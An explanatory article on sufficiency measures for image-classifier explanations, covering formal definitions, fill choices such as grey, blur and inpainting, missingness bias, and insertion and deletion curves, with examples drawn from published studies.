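# Measuring whether the revealed parts of an image are enough for a classifier's label

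## What does it mean for part of an image to be enough for a label?

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and returns a label for it, such as "bird" or "washbasin". It takes the image as a grid of pixels, usually of one fixed size, and gives every possible label a confidence between 0 and 1. The label with the highest confidence is its answer. ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which researchers most often test classifiers, has 1,000 labels in its standard version, so the highest confidence can be fairly low. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives the example of a photograph that the widely used classifier ResNet50 labelled "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46. A high confidence doesn't guarantee a correct label, because classifiers sometimes give wrong labels very high confidence.

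A modern classifier contains millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from them why a given photograph got its label. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain one label at a time, typically by pointing to a few regions of the image. Such an explanation implies that the classifier gave the label because of those regions. Measures of sufficiency test one part of this, which is whether the label would stay the same if only those regions were known.

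### From scores to a revealed set

Many of these explanations begin as an attribution map, which scores each pixel or patch by how much it mattered to the classifier's output. A patch is a small square of the image that is shown or hidden as a whole. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) divides each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. Other researchers prefer superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels of similar colour, because their edges follow the edges of objects in the image.

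An attribution map, usually shown as a heat map over the photograph, can't be tested for sufficiency until somebody uses its scores to choose a set of features. The usual method, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe it in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, is to rank the features from highest to lowest score and keep a subset. The kept patches are the revealed set, and the rest of the image is hidden.

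The map doesn't determine where to cut the ranking, so that has to be decided separately. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, counted a part of a bird as important if it held at least a certain percentage of the total attribution. That fixes the revealed set in advance, and the test then gives a yes or a no. Kelly and Chockler instead start from a blank image and add pixels in order of rank, running the classifier as they go, until the original label comes back. They measure how many pixels this takes, since a ranking that puts irrelevant pixels near the top will need more. Averaged over three classifiers and three collections of images, the ranking from their own tool, ReX, recovered the label with about 4% of the image, while the ranking from LIME, an older and very popular explanation method, needed about 14%.

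### Enough, and needed

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "bird". The beak is sufficient for that label if the classifier still outputs "bird" when we hide everything except the beak. The beak is necessary if hiding only the beak changes the label.

These two tests measure different things, and their results can differ when an image contains redundant cues. For a photograph showing a bird's beak and wing, one classifier might answer "bird" whenever either is visible. The beak alone is enough for the label, but hiding it changes nothing because the wing is still visible. The beak is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and so is the wing. A stricter classifier might answer "bird" only when both are visible. The beak alone no longer gets the label, and hiding it loses the label, so the beak is necessary but not sufficient. Because the photograph is the same in both cases, the difference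 comes from how each classifier combines its evidence, which an explanation is supposed to reveal.

Redundancy can also mislead anyone who runs only the necessity test. Hiding one region at a time would suggest that neither the beak nor the wing matters to the first classifier.

Real classifiers behave like the first one on some images. Shitole and colleagues give the example of a goldfinch photograph in which any one of three different regions, shown by itself, led the classifier VGGNet to answer "goldfinch" with high confidence. A single attribution map of that photograph would not show that each region was enough on its own. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) makes the general point that a small sufficient set can fail to be necessary because the hidden part also contains important features.

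Hesse and colleagues applied both tests to a controlled version of the bird example. They generated pictures of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The birds are drawn by computer, so any part can be left off. The "preservation check" keeps only the parts that an explanation marks as important and counts how often the label stays the same. The "deletion check" removes only those parts and counts how often the label changes. An explanation that marked all five parts would do very well on both, so they added a penalty for marking parts that make no difference. Some penalty of this kind is necessary because the whole image is always sufficient for its own label, so sufficiency is only informative when the revealed set is small.

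The word "enough" also leaves open some choices that a formal definition has to make, such as whether the revealed pixels must preserve the classifier's confidence as well as its label. Kelly and Chockler describe a photograph that ResNet50 labelled "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of its pixels was sufficient to produce the same label, but with a confidence of 0.04, which was still the highest among the 1,000 possible labels.

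Another choice is whether the label must stay the same when more of the image is revealed. Adding pixels to a set that was enough for a label can change the label, whereas in everyday speech, adding to something that is enough does no harm. In the ladybug photograph, Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that was sufficient for "ladybug", but when they revealed at most 20 more pixels of it, the label changed to a kind of newt. With the entire photograph visible, the label was "ladybug" again.

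### Something has to stand in for the hidden part

We can show a person only the beak by covering the rest of the image with a sheet of paper. This doesn't work for a classifier, because it computes its answer from every pixel, and a black pixel is as much an input as any other. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) points out that most models require all their features, so we can't remove one by simply withholding it. We have to simulate its removal instead. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counted 26 explanation methods that rely on simulated removal, and they differ in how they simulate it.

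The fill, which is whatever replaces the hidden part of the image, can add evidence of its own. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of painting the hidden part a constant green. The classifier may treat the green as grass and become more confident in animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes. Cropping the image to the beak doesn't avoid the problem, because the crop then has to be stretched to the size the classifier accepts.

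Strictly, a test measures whether the beak is sufficient when the rest of the image is grey, blurred, or replaced with plausible scenery, and the result can depend on which replacement is used. Hesse and colleagues avoided most of this problem by redrawing each bird without the missing parts and including such incomplete birds in the training images, so that a bird with no feet was not an unusual input for the classifier. This solution isn't available for photographs of real birds.

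### Enough for the classifier, for the truth, or for a person

People who say that a region is "enough" may mean that the classifier returns the same label from that region, that the region settles what the correct label is, or that a person who saw only that region could name the object.

A thought experiment from Dabkowski and Gal separates all three. Suppose that, in some collection of photographs, "polar bear" is the only label whose images contain snow. A classifier trained on the collection can get every polar bear right by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. For such a classifier, a revealed patch of snow is enough. The patch is also enough for the true label within the collection, since snow there always means polar bear, but not in other photographs, many of which show snow without a bear. A person who saw only the patch would say "snow" and have no reason to name an animal.

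Something close to this happens with real benchmarks. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images with ten labels. For each image, they kept the 5% of pixels that best preserved a classifier's confidence and set the rest to zero. Three standard classifiers trained on full images labelled between 92.5% and 94.8% of these reduced images correctly, within half a percentage point of their accuracy on full images. Four people labelled a sample of 100 reduced images and averaged 19.2% correct, where guessing would give 10%. People get about 94% on full images.

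The comparison isn't quite fair to the people, because Carter and colleagues picked images that the classifiers already labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence, and the classifiers in effect chose the pixels. But the gap is so wide that it still shows that pixels that are enough for a classifier can be close to useless for a person.

There is a bias in the other direction when people choose the regions. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) re-examined an experiment that had reduced photographs to the smallest crop people could still recognise. When the crop shrank one step further, the share of people who recognised the object fell by 0.71, while the drop for machine vision algorithms tested on the same crops was only 0.14. When Funke and colleagues let a classifier find its own smallest crops, its confidence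 in the correct label dropped by 0.99 at the next step. So both people and classifiers can recognise objects from small crops, and both fail abruptly below some limit, but their smallest crops differ. The gap in the original experiment, which had looked like a basic difference between human and machine vision, was measured on crops chosen for people.

Testing whether the regions are enough for the true label requires a separate experiment. Carter and colleagues trained new classifiers on only the chosen 5% of pixels from each image and tested them on pixels chosen the same way from new images. Accuracy was again between 92% and 95%. When they kept a random 5% of pixels instead, it fell to between 50% and 54%. This suggests that the chosen pixels contain information about the correct label, at least within CIFAR-10. However, a classifier had processed the whole image before the pixels were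 chosen, so the choice itself may have signalled the label.

The test on the original classifier does not depend on whether the label is correct. Kelly and Chockler found a sufficient set of pixels for "ox" in a photograph that the classifier MobileNet had wrongly labelled "ox". Each result is also specific to the classifier tested. Carter and colleagues took parts of images that one classifier had labelled with 94.8% accuracy and gave them to a second classifier, whose accuracy was 25.8%. The two classifiers had the same design and training data but started training from different random values.

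### Why anyone measures this

The most direct use is to check explanations. Different attribution methods often highlight different regions of the same image, and, as Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) note in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, a map may fail to reflect the classifier's reasoning. The correct explanation is generally not available for comparison, but anyone who can run the classifier can reveal only the regions a map highlights and see whether the label stays the same.

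Subhash and colleagues write that regulators also look to interpretable machine learning to audit algorithms for safety and fairness, especially where the stakes are high. Many of the examples are medical. Kelly and Chockler motivate their work with a classifier that reports a tumour in an MRI scan, where a doctor would want to know which part of the scan the report is based on. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* includes experiments on CT scans for bleeding in the brain. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies the same basic test to medical images. If masking part of an image doesn't change the classification, the unmasked part is enough.

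An auditor most wants to catch a classifier that gets the right answers from the wrong evidence. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this completely, because the test images may contain the same wrong evidence. Carter and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that scored well but turned out to rely on rulers in the photographs, which dermatologists had placed there when they already suspected cancer. In their own experiments on ImageNet, the pixels that were enough for the label "pizza" were mostly on the plate and the table, and those for "traffic light" were in the sky.

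If a ruler alone is enough for the label "cancer", the classifier has a serious fault, whatever else it can do. The classifier may still use the skin, since the lesion might also be enough by itself, like the wing in the bird photograph. To find out, the auditor has to hide the ruler and run the classifier again.

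## How is sufficiency defined, and how do the definitions differ?

To test whether a revealed set is sufficient, an auditor has to decide what to put in the hidden part of the image and how much the classifier's output may change. Researchers have made these choices differently, so the same revealed set can be sufficient under one definition but not under another.

Definitions of sufficiency can give very different answers, as a made-up classifier shows. It returns "bird" for any photograph that contains a beak, or both a wing and sky, and "not a bird" for everything else. Our photograph contains a beak, a wing and sky, so its label is "bird". We reveal only the wing and ask whether that is enough for the label.

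Let $x$ be the original image, $f(x)$ the classifier's label for it, $S$ the revealed set, and $x_S$ the part of $x$ in $S$. A completion is an image $z$ that matches $x$ on $S$, so $z_S = x_S$, and may differ anywhere else.

### One fixed fill

The simplest definition uses a single completion. We choose a fill $b$, such as plain grey, put it everywhere outside the revealed set, and check whether the label stays the same:

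$$f(x_S; b_{\bar S}) = f(x)$$

Here $\bar S$ is the hidden part, so $(x_S; b_{\bar S})$ is an image with the original contents inside the revealed set and the fill outside it. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) calls a set that passes this test a "baseline sufficient reason", where the baseline is the fill.

The wing fails if the fill contains neither a beak nor sky, because this classifier needs sky to go with a wing, but it passes if the fill is a plain blue that the classifier treats as sky. This is why Bassan, Eliav and Gur warn that the result depends heavily on the fill. They think the definition makes more sense for text, because some language models are trained with a special placeholder for missing words. Most image classifiers have had no comparable training.

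### Every possible completion

The strictest definition avoids choosing a fill, because the label has to survive all of them:

$$f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } z_S = x_S$$

The wing alone fails again, since some completions contain neither a beak nor sky. The beak passes because every completion of it contains a beak. The wing and the sky together also pass. Both sets are minimal, meaning that removing any part makes them insufficient, even though one has a single part and the other has two.

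Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, proposed minimal sets of this kind as explanations and called them "prime-implicant explanations", after a term from Boolean logic. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, called them "sufficient reasons". *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) treats both terms as synonyms of a third, "abductive explanation". Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, note that a sufficient reason originally had to be minimal, but they apply the term to any set that passes the test.

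A case study by Shih and colleagues shows how much more the strict definition can require than a fixed fill. They examined a classifier that guesses the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 yes-or-no votes. It correctly labelled one member, who had voted yes seven times, as a Republican. Three of those yes votes were enough to keep the label when every other vote was set to no, which amounts to a fixed-fill test with "no" as the fill. But at least nine votes had to stay fixed to keep the label whatever the other votes were. This decision had 30 different minimal sets.

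Adding a part to a photograph never makes the bird classifier drop the label "bird", so if a set of parts is enough for that label with the rest of the image left empty, it is enough with any other fill. Real image classifiers can lose a label when more of the image is revealed. In Kelly and Chockler's ladybug photograph, revealing a few more pixels of the ladybug changed the label to "newt".

The strict definition requires the label to stay the same for every possible completion of the revealed part. If only a bird's beak is revealed, one possible completion fills the rest of the photograph with a large dog, and a classifier that must choose one label may well choose "dog". If it does, the revealed part has to grow until there is no room for a dog. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports a common criticism of this definition, that it can lead to explanations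 that are too large or tell us too little.

A more practical definition considers only completions within a small distance of the original image. Bassan, Eliav and Gur call a set that meets this definition a "robust sufficient reason". However, I think calling such a set enough on its own is misleading, because the classifier still receives a slightly altered copy of the hidden part.

 

*OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) applies the strict definition to concepts instead of pixels. Each concept has a score between 0 and 1, and a linear formula turns the scores into labels. A set of concepts is sufficient if fixing their scores keeps the label the same, whatever scores the other concepts take. This is easy to check with a linear formula because, when the original label is compared with any one alternative, the worst case sets each concept outside the set to 0 or 1. However, the guarantee covers every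 combination of those scores, including some that may not correspond to any image.

### Most completions

A more forgiving definition tolerates some failures. It needs a distribution $D$ over images, which says how likely each completion is, and a failure rate $\delta$ that we are willing to accept:

$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\left[f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

If we draw completions at random, the label must stay the same at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the time. The probability that the label stays the same can also be used as a score on its own.

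With only the wing revealed, the classifier changes our photograph's label when the beak and the sky are both missing. If a separate coin flip decides whether each is present, both are missing with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the wing scores 0.75. If the beak is instead present with probability 0.9 and the sky with probability 0.6, again independently, both are missing with probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the wing scores 0.96. If we accept a failure rate of 0.05, the wing is sufficient under the second distribution but not under the first, although the classifier and the photograph are the same.

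Most of that 0.96 has little to do with the wing. If 90% of images contain a beak whatever we reveal, the label stays the same at least 90% of the time even with nothing revealed. A score is therefore more informative when compared with the score of an empty revealed set. If each of the three parts is independently present with probability 0.5, the empty set scores 0.625, and revealing the wing adds 0.125, for a score of 0.75.

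Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, stated this definition for classifiers with binary inputs and called a set that meets it a "δ-relevant set". In their version, each hidden input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the rest. Filling in the hidden pixels of a photograph this way would produce static. They write the required probability as $\delta$, while Bassan, Eliav and Gur write it as $1-\delta$, so a $\delta$ close to 1 is very demanding in the first paper and very lax in the second.

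*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) points out that the strict definition is the special case of the probabilistic one that allows no failures. This holds when coin flips choose the completion, because every completion then has some chance of occurring. Under a distribution of realistic photographs, a set could score 1 and still fail the strict definition, because the label could change on completions that never occur in practice.

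Accepting even a tiny failure rate can make the revealed set much smaller. Subercaseaux and colleagues give an example with 1,000 yes-or-no features, all of them "yes". The first feature is worth 1,000 points, each of the others is worth 1, and the classifier answers "yes" if the total reaches 1,250. Guaranteeing the label requires revealing the first feature and any 250 others. If we reveal only the first and set each of the other 999 by a coin flip, about 500 of them will come up "yes", far more than the 250 required, and the label stays the same with a probability of at least 0.999999.

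A drawback is that revealing more can lower the score, which can't happen under the strict definition. Suppose a different classifier answers "bird" if there is a beak, or if there is a wing and no propeller. We give it a photograph of a bird at an airfield, with a beak, a wing and a propeller. If we reveal the wing and flip a coin for each of the other two parts, the label stays "bird" unless the beak is missing and the propeller is present, so the score is 0.75. If we reveal the propeller as well, the label stays "bird" only if the beak is present, and the score falls to 0.5.

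Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that this drop disappears if we reveal the same features in every input and average the score over all inputs. That could be useful for a spreadsheet, where a given column always holds the same kind of information, but it is less useful for photographs, where the bird can be anywhere in the frame.

### The drop in confidence

The definitions so far look only at the label. An alternative is to measure how much confidence the classifier loses. Let $c(x)$ be its confidence in the original label when it sees the whole image. With a fixed fill, the gap is

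$$c(x) - c(x_S; b_{\bar S})$$

and with a distribution of completions, we can use the average confidence instead:

$$c(x) - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[c(z) \mid z_S = x_S\right]$$

A smaller gap means a more sufficient set. Suppose our first bird classifier's confidence in "bird" is 0.9 when its rule for birds is met and 0.1 otherwise. With the empty fill, revealing only the wing gives a gap of 0.8. If the fill instead includes the beak with probability 0.9 and the sky with probability 0.6, the rule is met with probability 0.96. The average confidence is then 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.868, and the gap is 0.032.

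The best-known version of this score comes from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets. *ERASER* defines sufficiency as the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence on the extracted snippets alone. It also defines "comprehensiveness", which measures necessity as the drop in confidence when the snippets are removed. The names are easy to misread, because a high comprehensiveness score is good for the explanation but a high sufficiency score is bad.

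When an explanation ranks words instead of selecting snippets, DeYoung and colleagues reveal the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the gaps over these five sizes, not over completions. They also scored random rankings for comparison. On movie reviews, the ranking from LIME had an average gap of 0.093, against 0.330 for a random one. On a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, a ranking based on the model's attention weights did worse than random, with an average gap of 0.583 against 0.487.

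The gap can also be negative. For one model that answered yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the average gap was −0.154 with LIME's ranking, so the model was on average more confident with most of the passage missing. A large negative gap counts as a better score, but it is still a discrepancy if the aim is to test whether the revealed words reproduce the model's behaviour.

### When the label and the confidence disagree

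Suppose a classifier with two labels has a confidence of 0.99 in "bird" for the whole photograph and 0.51 for every completion of some revealed set. The label never changes, so the set passes even the strict test, but the average confidence has dropped by 0.48 and the classifier is close to guessing. With more labels, the confidence can fall further without changing the label. The few pixels that kept Kelly and Chockler's "washbasin" label left a confidence gap of 0.56.

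The confidence gap can also be zero when the label often changes. Suppose the original confidence is 0.6, half of the completions give 0.9, and the other half give 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the gap is zero, but the label changes for half of the completions.

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, compared label agreement with average confidence. They chose average confidence because it is often easier to compute and because label agreement treats a confidence barely above the threshold the same as one of 0.99. They argue that a doctor cares more about the probability that a patient has cancer than about a yes-or-no answer.

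They also proved that a high average confidence guarantees a certain amount of label agreement. Let $T$ be the confidence at which a two-label classifier switches to "bird", and let $U$ be the highest confidence that any completion can reach. Completions that keep the label contribute at most $U$ to the average, and those that lose it contribute less than $T$. It follows that

$$\Pr[\text{label kept}] \ge \frac{\text{average confidence} - T}{U - T}$$

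For the wing, the average is 0.868, the threshold is 0.5 and the maximum is 0.9, so the formula guarantees that at least 92% of completions keep the label. The true figure is 96%. If every completion gives 0.51 and we know only that the maximum can't exceed 1, the formula guarantees just 2%, although every completion keeps the label. A high average is therefore good evidence that the label is stable, but we can't tell from a low average alone whether it is.

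### Testing explanations on real inputs

These definitions all alter a single image. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, instead search a collection of real inputs for others that the same explanation fits.

In their framework, an explanation $e(x)$ is some property of the input $x$. Their example is a classifier that names the type of landscape in a photograph. It labels one photograph "savannah", and the explanation is "contains a zebra". If containing a zebra is really enough, other photographs with zebras should also get the label "savannah". Local sufficiency is the fraction that do:

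$$m^s(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\left[f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ applies to } x'\right]$$

Global sufficiency is the average of $m^s(x)$ over the distribution $\mu$ of inputs that the classifier receives in practice. Unlike in the global score of Bassan, Huang and Katz, each input can have its own explanation.

If the explanation is "these pixels have exactly these values", the photographs it applies to are the completions of the revealed set, and local sufficiency is the probability from the definition that tolerates failures. The framework also covers properties like "contains a zebra", which no particular set of pixels can express. It requires only that we can check whether the property holds for a new input without knowing that input's label. Attribution methods such as LIME often don't meet this requirement, since we can't tell from a list of importance scores for one photograph which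 other photographs it is meant to cover. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore assess those methods only for consistency, a second measure they pair with sufficiency.

Consistency is the fraction of inputs with the same label among those that received the same explanation, whereas sufficiency also counts inputs that the explanation applies to but that received a different one. Suppose ten photographs contain zebras. Six receive the explanation "contains a zebra" and the label "savannah". The other four were taken in snow and receive the explanation "contains snow" and the label "tundra". The zebra explanation has a consistency of 1, because all six photographs that received it have the same label. Its sufficiency is only 0.6, because it also applies to the four labelled "tundra". A catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes the sufficiency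 measure as a comparison of inputs with equivalent explanations, which is closer to consistency.

Both measures depend on the population of inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues note that an explanation of an animal classifier could reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. When they split census records into two groups with different proportions of high earners, a different explanation method had the highest consistency in each group. A score from one collection of photographs may therefore not hold for another.

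### Anchors

The method that did best in the first group was anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, designed with sufficiency in mind. An anchor is a rule that nearly guarantees the label wherever it applies. For a model that judges whether a review is positive, one anchor is the presence of the words "not" and "bad". The precision of an anchor $A$ is the probability that an input satisfying the rule gets the original label:

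$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\left[f(z) = f(x) \mid A \text{ applies to } z\right]$$

A rule counts as an anchor if its precision reaches a chosen threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Among qualifying rules, they prefer the one with the largest coverage, meaning it applies to the most inputs.

An anchor's precision has the same formula as local sufficiency when the rule is the explanation, so Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the two are the same. Likewise, the average precision of all the anchors is the global sufficiency. But Dasgupta and colleagues use inputs that occur in practice, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues make new ones by altering the original. For an image, they keep the superpixels named in the rule and cover the rest with another photograph.

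Ribeiro and colleagues admit that the resulting images are quite unrealistic. In their example, the Inception-V3 classifier labelled a photograph "beagle", and the anchor consisted of several parts of the dog. The classifier still predicted "beagle" with more than 90% confidence when those parts appeared underwater, in the sky or with a human body. This tells us something about the classifier, since people would expect a beagle to have legs and not to be underwater, but it doesn't establish that the same anchor has a precision of 0.95 among real photographs.

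### When no two inputs share an explanation

To estimate local sufficiency on real inputs, we go through a collection of test images, pick out those to which the explanation applies, and count how many have the original label. The number of matching images needed doesn't depend on the size of the collection, but finding them may take a very long time if the explanation rarely applies.

For global sufficiency, Dasgupta and colleagues repeat this for every image in a sample of $n$ and take the average:

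$$\widehat{M} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(N_i > 1)\, \frac{L_i - 1}{N_i - 1}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of sampled images to which the explanation of image $i$ applies, and $L_i$ is the number of those that share image $i$'s label. Subtracting 1 excludes image $i$ itself, which would always match its own label. If the explanation applies to no other image in the sample, image $i$ contributes zero. The estimate therefore tends to be too low, and a score near zero may mean only that the sample was too small.

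Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of this estimate is at most $4/n + B^2$, where

$$B = \sum_{k} p_k \, e^{-(n-1) q_k}$$

Here $k$ indexes the possible explanations, $p_k$ is the share of inputs that receive explanation $k$, and $q_k$ is the share to which it applies. The term $4/n$ shrinks as the sample grows, regardless of the explanations. But $B$ stays large when many inputs have explanations that apply to almost no other inputs. $B$ becomes small only if the sample is at least comparable in size to the number of different explanations.

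One test of estimating sufficiency from a sample used decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of questions. The same tree was both the classifier and the explanation, so the true sufficiency was exactly 1. A very small sample gave an accurate estimate for a tree with 64 possible explanations, but for a tree with 2,048, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 records.

The extreme case is an explanation that highlights the entire input. Dasgupta and colleagues tested one on movie reviews by always selecting every word. Its true sufficiency is 1, because the model they used gives the same label to any two reviews with the same words. But no two reviews in the samples had the same words, so the estimate was 0. An explanation that always selected the first word got an estimate of 0.48, though there was no reason to expect it to be faithful.

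No estimator can reliably determine sufficiency from a finite sample in which every explanation is unique. To prove this, Dasgupta and colleagues consider an infinite collection of inputs, half with one label and half with the other. One method gives each input its own explanation, so its sufficiency is 1. A second method pairs inputs with opposite labels and gives both members of a pair the same explanation, so its sufficiency is 0.5. Any finite sample will almost certainly contain no complete pair, so each explanation will appear only once under either method, and the sample can't be used to tell the methods apart.

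Making explanations coarser can raise the estimated consistency, because more inputs then share each explanation. For SHAP, a popular method that assigns each feature a numerical importance, Dasgupta and colleagues prove that consistency is perfect. Yet their estimate on the census records was 0.02, because almost every record had its own set of values. When they rounded the values to one decimal place, the estimate rose to 0.95. However, the rounded values are a different explanation, and the proof doesn't cover them.

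Image regions are close to the worst case for finding exact matches in other photographs. A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 768 numbers, and another photograph would have to match all of them for the explanation "this patch looks exactly like this" to apply to it. Even two photographs of the same bird, taken a second apart, would be unlikely to match. An auditor can relax the explanation to "contains a beak", but then needs a reliable way to detect beaks, and the result no longer concerns the specific pixels revealed. To test those pixels, the auditor has to create the completions, and so must again choose what to put in the hidden part.

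## How does the filling of the hidden pixels change the score?

The simplest way to complete an image is to fill the hidden part with something meant to carry no information, such as black pixels, the average colour of the training images, random noise, or a blurred copy of what was there. Any of these may still affect the classifier's answer. The filled image can be so unlike the training images that the answer is close to arbitrary, and the fill can also act as evidence for a particular label.

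Filling the hidden pixels with grey can badly distort a sufficiency test. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives the example of a photograph that a classifier labelled "freight car" with a confidence of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch reduced the confidence to 0.391, but greying out pieces of the background and leaving the car visible reduced it to 0.003. This second drop is more likely to have happened because the classifier had never seen a photograph with grey holes in it than because the car was far from enough for the label.

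### Crosswords, mazes and balloons

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* and recorded how ResNet-50 labelled the results. When half of each image was hidden at random, the errors were concentrated in a few unrelated labels, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The black squares make a photograph look a bit like a crossword. Jain and colleagues call this distortion "missingness bias".

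The labels changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were hidden first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new labels mostly had little to do with the original one. Replacing black with the average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave much the same result. Agarwal and Nguyen found a similar pattern in the images that LIME creates by greying out random superpixels. About 20.5% of 100,000 such images got one of just three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom).

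Blur causes less of this because it leaves no hard edges, but it also hides less. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 images completely, the average confidence in the original label was still 0.32, compared with about 0.001 for a random guess. An auditor using blur would therefore measure considerable "sufficiency" even with nothing revealed. Blur tends to make a revealed set look more sufficient than it is, while black and grey fills tend to make it look less sufficient.

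### Insertion and deletion curves

Many published scores average over revealed sets of different sizes. The best known are the insertion and deletion curves in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). To draw an insertion curve, we start with a canvas that contains only the fill and add the original pixels, starting with those an attribution map ranks as most important. After each step, we run the classifier and plot its confidence in the original label against the fraction of the image revealed. The score is the area under the curve, and higher is better. For a deletion curve, we start with the original image and replace the most important pixels with the fill first. A good map makes the confidence fall quickly, so a lower score is better.

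Suppose we divide a photograph into four equal patches. The confidence is 0.1 with the bare canvas, then 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 as we add the patches. Each step covers a quarter of the image, and we multiply that width by the average of the confidences before and after it:

$$0.25 \times (0.40 + 0.75 + 0.85 + 0.90) = 0.725$$

A worse ranking of the same patches might give 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, for an area of 0.45.

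Each point on an insertion curve is a sufficiency test with a fixed fill, so the insertion score averages sufficiency over all sizes of the revealed set. The left end of the curve, where few pixels are visible, is the most informative, since almost any map does well once most of the image is visible. Deletion, which hides the most important pixels first, measures necessity. If we hide the least important pixels first instead, we get the insertion images in reverse order, and the area under the curve is again a sufficiency score.

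Now suppose we use a blurred canvas, and the confidences become 0.3, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.9. The area rises from 0.725 to about 0.79, although the photograph, the classifier and the ranking are the same. Petsiuk and colleagues used blur for insertion, and they note that it raised the scores of all the methods they compared. They chose it because the shape of the revealed region can be misleading on a plain canvas, where an oval region, for example, might get the label "balloon". For deletion they used a constant colour instead, because a good classifier can often guess the contents of a small blurred area from its surroundings.

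At the left end of the insertion curve, the fill covers most of the image. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) attributes 80% of the insertion score to images unlike those the classifier was trained on. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion instead because its early steps stay close to the original photograph. But deletion doesn't help an auditor who wants to know about sufficiency, because it measures how much the score falls when pixels are hidden.

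The area under an insertion or deletion curve can also fail to show that an explanation reveals far too much. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares two maps of the same image, one focused and one that highlights much more than the classifier needs. The maps had insertion scores of 0.981 and 0.986, and both had a deletion score of 0.118.

### Filling the gap with generated content

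An inpainter can fill the hidden part with something that looks like a photograph. To test whether this removes an object more thoroughly, Agarwal and Nguyen took 1,000 ImageNet photographs of birds, used a separate model to outline each bird, and replaced everything inside the outline. They counted how often the classifier Inception-v3 still named the right kind of bird.

| What replaced the bird | Images still labelled correctly |
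|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

The classifier was right more than a quarter of the time when the bird was blurred, about three times as often as when it was inpainted. Blur and grey both leave the bird's shape visible. The scenery may be real evidence for some species, so the 8.9% accuracy that remains with inpainting isn't necessarily a failure of the inpainter.

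Noise gave the lowest accuracy, but I wouldn't conclude that it is the best fill. Accuracy falls both when a fill removes the evidence and when it confuses the classifier, and the table doesn't distinguish between these effects.

This experiment hides the object and keeps the background, whereas a sufficiency test usually does the opposite. Agarwal and Nguyen also tried hiding the background, on 50 bird photographs, but the results were unrealistic. The inpainter, DeepFill-v1, had learned to continue a scene from its surroundings, so when it was given only a bird, it put feathers and beaks in the background.

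This is a serious problem for a sufficiency score. If we reveal a wing and the inpainter adds a beak, the classifier may label the image "bird" because of the beak, and we would wrongly credit the wing. Because of this result, Agarwal and Nguyen defined the most important region as the smallest one that made the classifier lose the label when inpainted, rather than the smallest one that kept the label when everything else was inpainted. The inpainter did help with smaller gaps. When they slid a patch over parts of the image outside the object's bounding box, the confidence changed by 0.09 on average with a grey patch and by 0.04 with an inpainted one.

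A better inpainter would fix the stray beaks, but not the problem that *Back to the Baseline* raises. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves only by the snow behind them. If we hide the snow, a good inpainter will probably put it back, because snow usually surrounds wolves in the photographs. The label then stays the same, so the wolf looks sufficient even though the classifier ignores it.

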